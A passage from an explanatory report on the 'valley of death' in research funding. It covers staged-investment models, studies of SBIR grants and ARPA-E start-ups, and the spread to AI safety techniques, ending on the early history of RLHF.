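- P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances that each stage succeeds once the project has reached it.
- r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the costs of funds. A dollar borrowed for the third stage costs 1 + r₃ dollars.

Suppose the product is a water filter. Finding a suitable membrane costs $1 million and succeeds one time in five. Building and testing a prototype costs $4 million and succeeds half the time. Building a factory and launching the filter costs $20 million and succeeds four times in five. The cost of capital is 25 per cent at every stage.

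All the income arrives at the end, so the entrepreneur has to work backwards from the last decision. Before the third stage, she expects to receive P₃V on average and must pay (1 + r₃)I₃ whether or not the launch succeeds. She goes ahead only if

V > (1 + r₃)I₃ / P₃

For the filter, this is 25 divided by 0.8, or 31.25. Dividing by P₃ spreads the cost of failed launches over the successful ones, since one success takes 1.25 launches on average and each launch costs 25 with interest.

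At the second stage, she has to cover the prototype as well as the launch that would follow it. Only 40 per cent of prototypes lead to a successful product, so each success has to pay for two and a half of them:

V > (1 + r₃)I₃ / P₃ + (1 + r₂)I₂ / (P₂P₃)

The new term is 5 divided by 0.4, or 12.5, and the threshold rises to 43.75. At the first stage, each success has to pay for twelve and a half research projects too:

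V > (1 + r₃)I₃ / P₃ + (1 + r₂)I₂ / (P₂P₃) + (1 + r₁)I₁ / (P₁P₂P₃)

The last term is 1.25 divided by 0.08, or 15.625, which brings the threshold to 59.375. A model with more stages works the same way, with one more term for each added stage.

The threshold falls as the project advances, from 59.375 to 43.75 to 31.25, because earlier money has already been spent and each success removes some of the risk. Under these assumptions, an entrepreneur who was willing to start will always be willing to continue after good results, so private investors never abandon a promising project in the middle.

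This holds even if the middle stage is especially risky. Suppose lenders demand a 100 per cent return on prototypes and still 25 per cent on everything else. The second threshold rises to 51.25 and the first to 66.875. Investors would previously have started a filter with a private value of 60, but now they would not, so the risk in the middle stage results in less research.

Some investors do reason this way. Ford and colleagues quote an angel investor whose group asked venture capitalists for their reaction before investing, and declined if the venture capitalists would not want to fund the company later.

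### What public money changes

Now suppose the filter is worth 70 to society. This exceeds 59.375, so the project is worth starting, but the maker can keep only part of the 70. The outcome depends on how much it can keep and who pays for the first stage.

| Private value | If only private investors pay | If public money pays for the first stage, and it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Investors start the project and continue while it succeeds | Investors continue, and public money has replaced some of theirs |
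| 50 | Nobody starts it | Investors continue |
| 40 | Nobody starts it | Investors abandon it at the second stage |

The project in the last row dies in the valley of death. It exists only because somebody paid for the research without asking whether investors would want the result. Ford and colleagues call this non-economic activity, without meaning it as a criticism. Their examples include government grants for basic science, university research intended to please alumni donors, inventors who run up credit card debts on hopeless projects, and company laboratories that have lost touch with the business side. They suspect government is the most important of these sources.

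The 2009 abstract goes further and says that the standard explanations for low investment "are not the cause of this phenomenon". The earlier study called risk and spillovers essential but insufficient alone, and the example supports that wording. Public money brings the project to the middle stage, where it stops because the maker can keep too little of its value. If the maker could keep the whole 70, investors would take over every successful filter from the public laboratory, and there would be no valley.

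Abandoning the filter is a loss to society. When the research has succeeded and the private value is 40, continuing has an expected cost of 17.5, an expected return to the investor of 16, and an expected value to society of 28. A grant slightly above 1.5 would persuade the investor to continue and save an expected social gain of 10.5. This is a strong argument for bridge funding, but the official awarding the grant must know what the filter is worth to the investor. If the private value is 50, the same grant pays for work the investor would have funded anyway.

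Paying for the whole second stage would also move the valley. Filters with a private value between 31.25 and 43.75 would survive, because investors would take them over for the launch. Those with a lower private value would reach a working prototype and then be abandoned. A bridge grant therefore changes the outcome for a limited range of projects, and which projects those are depends on how much of the benefit their makers can keep.

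In *Moving towards impact when evaluating research programs*, their introduction to the journal issue containing the article, Wagner and Jordan (2009) called the explanation "new and provocative". Based on it, they suggested that governments seeking a higher economic return might invest more in the middle stage or coordinate projects better across all the stages. Ford wrote in slides on the model that moving public funds between stages can shrink the valley, but Ford and colleagues left open how best to divide a fixed sum among the stages.

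### A simulation of 1,000 projects

Ford and colleagues illustrated the argument by simulating 1,000 projects with random costs, odds and values. Average investments were 5, 10 and 50 units for the three stages, and the average social value was 900. Each project's private value was a random fraction of its social value. They then compared four regimes. In the first, a planner funds every project whose social value justifies its cost. In the second, investors consider only private value. The third adds a higher cost of funds at the second stage. In the fourth, public money pays for every socially useful project at the first stage, and private investors decide after that.

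| Regime | Funded at stage 1 | Funded at stage 2 | Funded at stage 3 | Innovations | Socially useful projects funded at stage 2, after success at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 | 100% |
| Private investors | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 | 100% |
| Private investors, costlier funds at stage 2 | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 | 100% |
| Public money at stage 1, private investors after that | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 | 72% |

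Only the last regime has a valley, since investors turn down 46 of the 164 useful projects that come out of the public laboratories. It also produces more innovations than private funding alone, 38 instead of 27. The paper wrongly gives this increase as 38 to 52, which are the numbers of projects funded at stage 3.

The purely private regime has no valley because it drops projects earlier. It funds only 41 per cent of the socially useful ones at the first stage and produces 26 fewer innovations than the planner, while the regime with the valley produces 15 fewer. A government could remove this valley by ending its support for basic research, but the country would be worse off. A large number of promising inventions that nobody develops may therefore be a by-product of a generous research policy.

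The authors warned that the simulation was not meant to reflect real outcomes. The 100 per cent figures follow from the assumption that investors foresee everything, and the 72 per cent depends on how much of the social value the simulation happened to assign to the makers. The simulation shows that a valley can arise in this way, but not how large it would be in any real industry.

### Where investors choose to specialise

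The second mechanism is that investors charge more to fund projects they understand poorly. Ford and colleagues placed the three stages on a line running from scientific to commercial expertise, with basic research at 0, commercial production at 1 and the middle stage at a point x between them. An investor chooses a position on this line and understands projects less well the further away they are. The extra charge is kd²/2, where d is the distance between the investor and the project and k is a constant that reflects how costly ignorance is.

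The investor picks the position, l, that makes the expected extra charge over the whole project as small as possible. The result is an average of the stages' positions, in which each stage counts according to its cost and the chance that the project reaches it:

l = (xP₁I₂ + P₁P₂I₃) / (I₁ + P₁I₂ + P₁P₂I₃)

For the water filter, with the middle stage halfway along the line, the investor's best position is 0.63. If the government pays for all the basic research, I₁ drops out of the formula and the best position becomes 0.86, which is further from both the laboratory and the prototype. With k set to 1, the extra charge on prototype money rises from 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The paper concluded that public support for basic research may widen the valley by drawing investors towards the market.

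The valley does not widen if the same investor also pays for the launch, as the model assumes. The investor moves to 0.86 because that position minimises the combined charge on the two remaining stages. Money for the prototype costs more, but money for the factory costs less, and the factory needs far more of it. With the new charges, the three-stage condition lowers the value the filter needs at the second stage from 45.5 to 44.6. The mechanism widens the valley only if whoever funds the prototype does so alone and gains nothing from the cheaper launch, as when an angel investor expects a venture fund to take over later on unknown terms.

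They gave a better reason why few investors specialise in the middle. An investor could learn to judge prototypes as well as launches, but learning has a fixed cost that is lost if the project fails. In the filter example, the extra expertise pays for itself only if it costs less than about half a million dollars, an eighth of what the prototype costs. Middle-stage investments are often small, but checking each one still takes a lot of work. The economist Josh Lerner, whom they cite, observed that a typical venture capitalist is responsible for no more than a dozen investments. The middle also requires moderate amounts of both scientific and commercial knowledge, so an investor may have to pay to learn both.

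This part of the argument leads to testable predictions. The valley should be shallower where investors can apply lessons from one project to the next, and where the middle stage is almost purely technical or almost purely commercial. Ford and colleagues suggested that such differences might help explain why people generally see no valley in pharmaceuticals, but they did not collect data to test the predictions. They also conceded that public research might draw investors back towards the middle by supplying more projects worth funding there, and that investors have no reason to move if the government pays for research they would never have funded.

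### What the model leaves out

The result that only non-economic funding can create a valley depends on several simplifications, most importantly that the investor knows the odds from the beginning. Suppose a filter has a private value of 60, so investors start it without public help. The membrane works, but the results show that the launch has a 55 per cent chance of success instead of 80. The second threshold is now 63.6, and the investors stop. Society values the filter at 70 and would have continued, so a useful project ends midway even though no public money was involved.

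Ford and colleagues discuss a related case, the accidental by-products that research often yields and that a company may not want to develop. The weak glue behind Post-it notes, for example, came out of an attempt to make a strong one. They answer that investors act on expectations, not accidents, so the backward reasoning still describes how investors decide. That is true of the decision to start, but early research is meant to find things that nobody could have expected. Such surprises must be common, and the model does not estimate how many useful projects they stop.

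The example also assumes that the product's value is fixed. In practice, a rival may launch a similar filter halfway through, and the private value may drop from 60 to 40. Investors would then abandon the project, and that might be the right decision for society too, since the rival's filter already provides some of the benefit. People who count abandoned inventions would record a valley of death failure whether or not the decision was right for society.

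The model also assumes a single investor who pays for all three stages and knows as much as the entrepreneur. Suppose instead that a second investor takes over after the research and cannot tell filters with a private value of 60 from filters with a private value of 20. If half are of each kind, the average is 40, below the threshold of 43.75, so the second investor refuses them all. A private backer who foresaw this would not pay for the research. A public agency would, and the good filters would then be abandoned at the middle stage along with the bad. The information gap that Branscomb and Auerswald described therefore adds to the valley that public funding reveals, by stopping some projects that investors would have funded had they known more.

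Finally, projects in the model move in only one direction. Ellwood, Williams and Egan, who studied six technology projects together with the people involved, complained that earlier research on the valley had implied a linear progression or had focused on intermediaries that pass on government money. Returning to an earlier stage matters because the thresholds fall from one stage to the next. A publicly funded filter with a private value of 50 would normally survive the second stage. But if the prototype's failure sends the team back to look for another membrane after the grant has run out, investors face the first threshold of 59.375 again. They will refuse, although they were willing to pay for the prototype a year earlier.

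### Ferguson's test on university inventions

Ferguson's *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death* (2014), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southern Mississippi, compared what American legislators believed about the valley with figures on research spending. It examined the system created by the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities own and license inventions from federally funded research. By 2011, university licensing offices had received about 300,000 reports of inventions that never reached the market, while 38,473 active licences were earning some $2 billion a year.

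He first searched the Congressional Record from January 1991 to November 2013. The phrase "valley of death" appeared 118 times. Of these uses, 84 concerned innovation, and the rest were mostly about war and soldiers. Speakers linked the valley to funding in 61 of the 84 and placed it in the middle of the development process in 64. Only 20 blamed market conditions such as risk or weak demand. All 84 date from 2001 or later, and they were most frequent in years when a particular programme needed renewal, such as 2009 and 2011, when Congress debated federal grants to small research firms. By this count, a shortage of money had become the standard explanation in Congress, and speakers who want to renew a grant programme have a clear reason to prefer it.

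Ferguson then looked for the valley in National Science Foundation spending data for 1998 to 2011. He compared federally funded university research with research that companies funded with their own money. The figures below are annual averages in billions of 2005 dollars.

| Type of research | Universities, federal money | Of which linked to inventions (estimate) | Companies, own money |
|---|---|---|---|
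| Basic | 20.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Applied | 5.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 |
| Development | 1.2 | 0.3 | 159.6 |
| Total | 26.5 | 6.0 | 206.3 |

Universities spent 76 per cent of this money on basic research and less than 5 per cent on development. For companies, the shares were 4 per cent and 77 per cent. Plotted as percentages, the two lines slope in opposite directions and cross at applied research, which reproduces the familiar drawing of the valley. The valley disappears when the spending is plotted in dollars, because the combined total for universities and companies rises from $28.7 billion on basic research to $43.4 billion on applied research and $160.8 billion on development. The drawing's shape comes partly from the use of percentages, which don't show that companies spent almost eight times as much as universities.

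In the last step, Ferguson tried to isolate the university research that had led to inventions by multiplying the average number of inventions reported each year, about 14,800, by the average federal research grant, about $397,000. By this estimate, companies outspent universities by about two to one in basic research, 32 to one in applied research and 600 to one in development. He concluded that the gap does not depend on the stage of development, that inventions die from "natural market causes", and that the evidence favours the Darwinian sea.

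The spending figures justify only part of this. They undermine the idea that the country spends little on applied research, but a gap between what universities and companies spend is different from a shortage of money for university inventions. Most of the $38.1 billion went to companies' own projects, and we can't tell from the total how much of it a professor with a new membrane could have obtained. Later stages also cost more, as they do in the model of Ford and colleagues, so spending can rise at every stage while the middle still receives too little. The figures therefore don't settle whether a funding gap exists, which Branscomb and Auerswald had judged extremely difficult to test.

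The data also have no category for early-stage technology development, a gap they share with the surveys available to Branscomb and Auerswald. The company survey left out firms with fewer than five employees, where many inventors trying to turn a discovery into a product work. Ferguson assumed that invention money was split across the three types of research in the same proportions as all university research. Ferguson also allowed one average grant for each invention, though an invention may draw on several grants or on part of one.

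His thesis also contains an estimate that fits badly with its conclusion. He calculated that the inventions that never reached the market could have earned universities about $18 billion a year in royalties, which he translated into $600 billion of lost sales. This assumes the unsuccessful inventions were as valuable as the successful ones. If the market had selected the fittest, most of the others would have been worth much less, and the loss would be a small fraction of that sum.

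Counting unlicensed inventions also leaves out the other ways in which university knowledge reaches companies. Ferguson reports a survey by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) of 1,478 managers of industrial laboratories. About 41 per cent rated publications and reports as at least moderately important sources of university research, compared with 36 per cent for informal contact, 17.5 per cent for patents and 9.5 per cent for licences. A company may learn what it needs from the paper and never license the patent, and the licensing office would then count the invention as a failure.

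Ferguson agrees with Ford and colleagues that investors turn down most of these inventions because they expect to earn too little from them. Ferguson took this as a sign that the inventions were economically unfit. But in the three-stage model, investors would also reject a filter worth 70 to the public if its maker could keep only 40. Neither study measured what any real invention was worth to its maker or to anyone else, so it is unknown how many abandoned inventions resemble that filter.

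## Evidence from clean energy and other research-based firms, 2010 to 2026

By 2010 many officials and investors in the United States wanted public finance to carry clean-energy start-ups through the valley of death. Andrew Hargadon, who taught entrepreneurship at the University of California, Davis, called this "a well-intentioned but dangerous policy" in *Into the Valley of Death*. He wrote that blaming the valley for the death of start-ups is like saying that most patients die of heart or lung failure. Almost every failed company runs out of money at the end, so running out of money does not explain the failure. He wanted policymakers to look for the underlying causes, as doctors do when they record what led to heart failure.

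By his account, a start-up also needs equipment, knowledge and contacts, and its balance sheet shows little about its knowledge or contacts. Energy is a large, entrenched industry, and regulators and established firms influence it in ways newcomers rarely see. Public money could keep a company in business without fixing its plans, and "financial capital may be the last form of capital startups need".

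This is close to the Darwinian sea model's prediction that extra money mostly delays the failure of projects that lack something else. Hargadon offered no data, and the remedies he praised were training and networking programmes at his own university. But others could test the claim by comparing firms that won grants with similar firms that did not.

### Firms on either side of the award line

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell ran this test on the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Congress created the programme in 1982 to make federal agencies reserve part of their outside research budgets for small firms, and it paid out around $2.5 billion in 2017. At the Department of Energy, a first grant of up to $150,000 pays for about nine months of work to prove a concept. Winners can then apply for up to $1 million over two years to demonstrate it more fully. The government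 takes no shares in the firm and requires no matching money.

Earlier evaluations disagreed about whether the awards helped firms grow. Josh Lerner found in 2000 that firms with awards grew faster than comparable firms, mainly in regions with plenty of venture capital. Scott Wallsten argued the same year that the programme might be choosing firms that would have grown anyway. Neither could observe what the winners would have done without the money.

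Howell came closer to an answer because the department ranks its applicants. In a competition on solar-powered desalination, for instance, outside experts review the proposals and an official ranks the firms. A separate office decides how many awards to give. The official doesn't know that number when ranking the firms, so can't deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff. If there are two awards, the firms in second and third place are probably much alike, but only one of them gets $150,000. Comparing firms just above and just below the cutoff approximates a lottery among them, and economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

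The slides for *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (J. David Brown and Howell, 2018) describe a sample of 5,021 applications, which the Department of Energy's fossil energy and renewable energy offices ranked in 428 competitions from 1995 to 2013. Competitions averaged about eleven applicants and 1.7 awards. With so few firms in each, neighbours in the ranking could still differ in quality. Howell found that a firm's rank did not predict its later results, which makes the comparison more convincing.

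She had access to the confidential rankings because she worked for the department as an unpaid employee, and she later wrote a report for it. She was connected to the agency she was evaluating, although some of her findings were unflattering to it.

### What the small grant did

Howell reported in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), the working paper behind the article, that the small grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. More than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. The published article also reports that the chance roughly doubled. Patents and revenue rose too, but the estimates differ between versions of the work. The middle column below comes from two summaries of the article, the National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs* and NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for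 Clean-Energy Startups*. The last column comes from Howell's report to the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), which matched about 2,100 of the firms to census records.

| Effect of the small grant | Working paper, 2014 | Article, 2017 | Report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | From 10% to 19% | Up 9 percentage points | Not measured |
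| Patents | Three times more within three years | Up at least 30%, weighted by citations | Up about 250%, weighted by citations |
| Revenue | Chance of having any rises from 52% to 63% | Chance of having any doubles; 30% more among firms that have some | Up 15% |
| Survival | No robust effect | Positive effect | Not measured |
| Employees | Not measured | Not measured | Up 19% |

The direction of the patent effect is much better established than its size. Patents are weighted by citations, so a patent counts for more when later patents cite it. On this measure, firms average 12 after applying, but the median firm has none, so a few prolific firms can change the average a lot. The revenue figures also need care, since a rise from 52 to 63 per cent is far from a doubling. Only the venture capital result is the same in every version that measured it.

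A hundred small grants cost about $15 million and lead to about nine more venture-backed firms, or roughly $1.7 million per additional firm. Eighty-one of the hundred winners raise no venture capital, though many may not have wanted any. A preliminary paper by Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, found that firms with these grants pursue very different strategies from the venture-backed firms they are often compared with. Jerry Coughter, summarising the paper for SSTI, a non-profit that promotes regional innovation programmes, reported that the grant winners had three times as many patents per firm as venture-backed firms and nearly eight times as much federal contracting, but 15 per cent fewer employees. Venture capital is therefore a convenient but incomplete measure of success.

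Which firms benefited supports the valley model's account of the cause. The grant helped most where private money was hardest to find: among the youngest firms, firms without patents, makers of hardware, and firms in new fields such as solar and wind. It had no measurable effect in coal and natural gas. It also helped more in years when venture investors made fewer deals, which would be hard to explain if bad plans were the usual problem.

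But the grants changed the outcome for only a minority of winners, as the sea model predicts. Each earlier award from the programme also cut the effect of the next one on patents by about 20 per cent. Seven companies in the data had applied more than fifty times each. Hargadon's warning seems to apply more to these firms than to a young company with its first grant.

### Why the large grant did little

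The large grant had no measurable effect on venture capital, revenue or employment. It doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents, from an average of 20, but the gain shrank and lost statistical significance when the sample included previous winners. Per dollar, this gain was much smaller than the small grant's.

These figures suggest the department was spending most of its grant money on the wrong size of grant. In 2012 it paid $38 million for 257 small grants and $112 million for 111 large ones. Brown and Howell calculated that the $112 million could have funded small grants for another 750 firms. A simple valley model would instead predict that larger grants get more projects to market.

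The programme's rules explain part of the result. Howell reported in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 NBER summary of her research, that almost 40 per cent of small-grant winners never applied for a large one, and that those with venture capital were especially likely not to apply. A firm was ineligible if outside investors owned more than half of it or if it had changed its business strategy. The second rule excluded start-ups that had learned from their prototypes that they should sell something else.

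The evidence about the large grant is also weaker. Too few firms applied in each competition to compare neighbours in the ranking, so Howell compared winners with losers in general. Winners were probably already better firms, so this comparison should exaggerate the benefit, but Howell still found little. The result covers only the firms that chose to apply under those rules, and a large grant might have done more for the firms that left.

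### A prototype or a seal of approval

A $150,000 award could bring in an investor in several ways. It might certify the firm, because experts have examined the technology and approved it. The cash might make the firm worth more, regardless of how the firm spends it. Or the firm might use the money to build a prototype and show investors that the technology works.

Howell tested whether the grants worked by certifying firms' quality to investors, who see which firms won but never see the rankings. An award is a useful sign only if the department ranks firms by something that matters to investors, in which case higher-ranked firms should do better later. They did not, so a rational investor would learn nothing from the award. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed that the grants did not serve as a certificate. Investors who overrate government experts might still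 be impressed, and Howell did not claim to have ruled this out, but she thought certification could not account for so large an effect.

Santoleri et al. had more direct evidence from a European grant programme with a similar award line. Some firms there received a mark of quality but no money, and their performance did not improve. Santoleri et al. also concluded that funding explained the effect of the grants.

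The large grant had less effect per dollar than the small one. If cash alone were responsible, it should have had more, because outside finance becomes more expensive as a firm needs more of it. Howell therefore preferred prototyping as the explanation. Her example is Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that generates electricity from ocean waves. It won a small grant in May 2011 for modelling and prototype tests, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive credited the proof-of-concept work.

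Howell's case against certification is stronger than her case for prototyping, which she reached largely by ruling out other explanations. One of those steps relies on the large grant, where the evidence is weakened by problems with who applied. The department does not monitor how firms spend the money, so she could not observe the prototypes. In their 2018 slides, Brown and Howell also left open the possibility that the money helps founders keep more equity, since a firm with a grant needs to sell fewer shares.

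Her findings contradict what company researchers told Branscomb and Auerswald, that federal awards were valuable as an outside endorsement. Both may be right, because those researchers had to convince their own managers, and managers in large companies may rely on experts more than venture capitalists do. If Howell is right about prototypes, the lack of money and the information gap are parts of the same problem. A venture capitalist cannot judge a wave generator from a proposal, and the firm cannot afford to build one for the investor to judge. A modest grant pays for a prototype, which gives the investor the missing evidence.

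### When more money made no difference

Later studies by Howell and her colleagues show how much the result depends on a programme's design. The US Air Force runs its own version of the small-business grants. In its conventional competitions it asks for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. According to the NBER summary, winning an open competition raised a firm's chances of seeing the military adopt its technology and of raising venture capital, and led to more patents and more original ones. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, either then or between 2003 and 2017.

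Open competitions attracted younger firms with less history of defence work, which explains part of the difference. But even among firms that applied to both kinds of competition, the open awards had a larger effect, apparently because a firm could develop a product that it could also sell elsewhere. A conventional award paid a firm to solve a problem that someone else had chosen, and the result often had no other buyer. A shortage of funds cannot explain the remaining difference, since both kinds of award provided money.

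Tax credits for angel investors are an even clearer example of adding only money. In US states that introduced them, the number of angel investments rose by about 18 per cent, but Howell and her co-authors found no increase in new high-technology firms or in jobs. Much of the money went to slow-growing firms, and some went to deals that founders' relatives and colleagues would have made anyway. Professional investors mostly ignored the credits, and one told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss".

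All these studies measure what happens to the firms that receive the money. The economist Adam Jaffe told the National Academies that the usual argument for such grants rests on benefits to others, which a study of recipients misses. The evidence on those benefits is mixed. Howell found in a working paper that the grants had no effect on citations to the firms' patents, and took this as a sign that little knowledge spread. Cohen et al. (2026) think the department's awards can stimulate complementary work at other firms, and Santoleri et al. found that the European grants led people to start more firms in the same regions and industries.

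### Start-ups funded by ARPA-E

The Department of Energy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2009 on the model of the defence research agency DARPA. Its programme directors are technical experts on short appointments. They choose which projects to fund largely on their own judgement, manage them closely, help with commercialisation and can cancel them.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows the 25 start-ups that received some of ARPA-E's first awards, in 2010. Within a sample of 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded from 2005 to 2010, it compares the 25 with three groups: applicants that ARPA-E rejected but publicly encouraged, start-ups with grants from the Department of Energy's renewable energy office, and the remaining companies.

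From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (uncertainty range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjusting for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The rejected applicants and the start-ups funded by the renewable energy office had no such advantage.

The business results were less impressive. About 52 per cent of the ARPA-E start-ups raised venture capital after 2010, against 40 per cent of other clean-technology start-ups, but the difference was within the margin of error. The ARPA-E start-ups were also not clearly more likely to survive to 2019, be acquired or go public. The researchers concluded that ARPA-E had not fully dealt with the valley of death.

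A sample of 25 firms is too small to establish Physics Today's claim that the ARPA-E start-ups had fared no better than start-ups that never applied. The estimate for venture funding ranges from 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar companies raised, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage to a fivefold advantage. Goldstein and colleagues called the result tentative.

A larger sample would also not remove the effect of how the agency chose its winners. A programme director may be able to tell which of two founders is the better engineer, even if nothing in their records shows it. If the better engineer wins the award and goes on to file more patents, the comparison credits all of them to the agency, though she would have filed some anyway. Adjusting for age, field and past patents removes only differences that somebody has recorded. Howell could avoid this problem because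 the department ranked every firm and set the cutoff for awards afterwards. ARPA-E published no scores, so Goldstein and colleagues could not separate the effect of the award from the skill of the people who chose the winners.

ARPA-E did not fund firms at random, but the comparison still makes two explanations unlikely. If inventive firms were simply more likely to apply to ARPA-E, the rejected applicants should also have patented more than other start-ups, and they did not. If any public grant raised patenting, firms with grants from the renewable energy office should have patented more, and they did not either. The remaining explanations are that ARPA-E helped its firms to invent, or that its staff were good at spotting inventive firms. Expert judgement matters in both explanations, and it is scarce in the Darwinian sea.

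The rejected applicants raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of similar start-ups that had never applied, even though ARPA-E had picked them out of a much larger pool for encouragement. Firms that approach ARPA-E may have riskier and more expensive plans than most, in which case the award brought the winners up to the level of ordinary start-ups, or the agency may merely have turned down the weaker applicants. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

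### Two valleys

The agency's firms patent twice as much but do not clearly do better in business, so some later problem remains unsolved. Hargadon had already described two problems in clean technology. Some teams need between $50,000 and $5 million to turn laboratory science into an industrial process. Others have a working process and need money for a full-sized plant. In 2013 Scientific American's *How to Unlock Life-Changing Technologies Now Waiting in the Labs* called a similar pair "twin valleys of death", although its second valley was testing and perfecting a product before launch. It blamed the decline of big corporate laboratories, which used to take a technology through both stages.

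Funding a first plant poses the same problem as funding a prototype, but at a much higher cost. Investors want proof that the process works at scale before they fund a plant, and only a plant can provide it. A $150,000 grant may be enough to solve this problem for a prototype, but Howell's data contain no grant large enough to solve it for a plant. Similarly, in the three-stage model of Ford and colleagues, a grant covering the whole middle stage could move the valley of death to the launch.

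From 2006 to 2008, venture capitalists tried to finance this later stage by putting large sums into clean energy, expecting returns like those from software and medicine. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to slow development, heavy capital needs and competition from established producers of the same commodity. A new kind of solar cell produces the same electricity as a coal plant, so customers will pay no more for it. Investment firms told the US Government Accountability Office that they "generally do not fund projects that rely on unproven technologies", and one public company said its own projects had to return at least 20 per cent a year.

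Two valleys of death describe energy hardware better than one. But if every costly stage can have its own valley, the metaphor no longer identifies a particular stage where public money is needed. It means that projects may stall wherever the next step costs more than anyone will risk on the existing evidence, which is close to the Darwinian sea model.

### A firm that keeps improving its technology

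*Investigating the Valley of Death and Dynamics of Deep Tech Commercialization* (2025), a conference paper, examines a cause of the valley of death inside the firm. Deep tech means products based on difficult science, which usually need a lot of capital and time. The paper simulates one deep tech company month by month over ten years. The company divides its budget between improving its technology and winning customers. Every two years, investors assess the maturity of its technology, the number of interested customers and its remaining cash.

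The simulation compares two versions of the company. Both start with a grant and raise venture capital in month 24, and around month 31 the technology becomes good enough to sell. One version shifts its budget towards customers as the technology matures, and eventually spends about 74 per cent of it on turning interest into sales. It raises $481,000 in month 48, $3.4 million in month 72 and $25 million in month 96, and ends with 488 customers. The other version keeps refining the product and spends about 10 per cent of its budget on sales. Its cash falls too low in month 42, and investors refuse to fund it in month 48.

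Both companies receive money at the same time and only one survives, which is broadly consistent with Hargadon's argument. But the modellers chose the two spending patterns, and the difference in outcome follows from that choice. They checked the simulation against the familiar curve of a start-up's cash, which they had built it to reproduce, and against interviews with the founders of one Finnish biomaterials company. The model has no competitors in it, and its failing company keeps operating for years with almost no cash. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it can't show how many firms fail this way.

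The lead author has worked for Zaz Ventures, a consultancy that helps deep tech companies raise money, and the paper draws on observations made there. Consultants are well placed to see scientists neglect their customers, but they are also paid to advise those scientists. Even so, the explanation agrees with Branscomb and Auerswald's older point that researchers often have little reason to do the dull work that follows a proof of principle.

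### Which costs would an algorithm share?

The cost of a first plant falls mainly on hardware firms, since an algorithm needs no factory. Howell notes that energy start-ups need more capital and time than the software and biotechnology firms that venture capitalists usually finance, and the grants she studied had a larger effect on venture funding for hardware firms than for software firms. Goldstein and colleagues observed that when investors returned to energy, they seemed interested mainly in digital products. The nearest equivalent to a first plant in AI is a full-scale pretraining run, so a safety technique that changes pretraining may face a second valley of death, while a separate monitor probably does not.

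Prototypes can be expensive in software as well as in energy. Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010, had by then taken seven years of work and $175 million, most of it from a DARPA programme with 22 partners. An energy start-up with $150,000 can usually buy the parts for its prototype, but outside researchers in AI safety may be unable to buy the access to frontier models they need.

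Hardware firms and algorithm makers also both have to move people and budgets from research to users, and to convince buyers who cannot easily judge the invention. Buyers can try a program sooner than a wave generator, which should make them easier to convince. This helps less when the program is meant to prevent a rare failure, because a short trial probably won't show whether it works.

Clean energy and AI safety techniques can also both have benefits that nobody pays for. Howell pointed out that without a price on carbon, clean-energy firms have trouble charging for cleaner air, because the people who gain from it are not the ones buying the electricity. A company that adopts a safety technique may likewise end up with slower answers or fewer customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who never use its product.

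## Learning from human preferences: a technique that was adopted, 2008 to 2026

Some safety techniques benefit the company that adopts them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. University researchers began working on the basic idea in 2008 or earlier, using games and simple robots. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind later developed RLHF, partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. By 2022 OpenAI had used it to train models for customers, who liked the results.

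### A Tetris player that learned from approval

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and gradually favours those that earn more. This suits games, which have scores, but most real tasks have no score.

In *TAMER* (2008), Bradley Knox, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, and his supervisor, Peter Stone, trained an agent with a person's feedback instead of a score. A trainer watched the agent play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. From these signals the agent built a model that predicted how much approval any move would receive, and it chose the move with the highest prediction. It could therefore keep playing after the trainer had left.

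Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Of the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone listed for comparison, the best cleared five lines by then, and the others were still playing at random. But the human-trained agents had roughly peaked, and most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the agent any more. One of the self-taught programs cleared more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games of practice.

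The National Science Foundation and DARPA paid for this work. A year later, Knox and Stone reported in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that ordinary users could train agents on two tasks without anyone writing down a reward. They originally wanted faster learning because robots wear out while they practise and because an untrained agent's mistakes are expensive in some settings.

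### Comparisons in place of scores

A trainer's scores are hard to learn from because, as Knox and Stone noted, people raise their standards as a pupil improves. A move that earns praise in the first game may earn none in the third. Several academic groups asked people for comparisons instead, since a person can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to score either.

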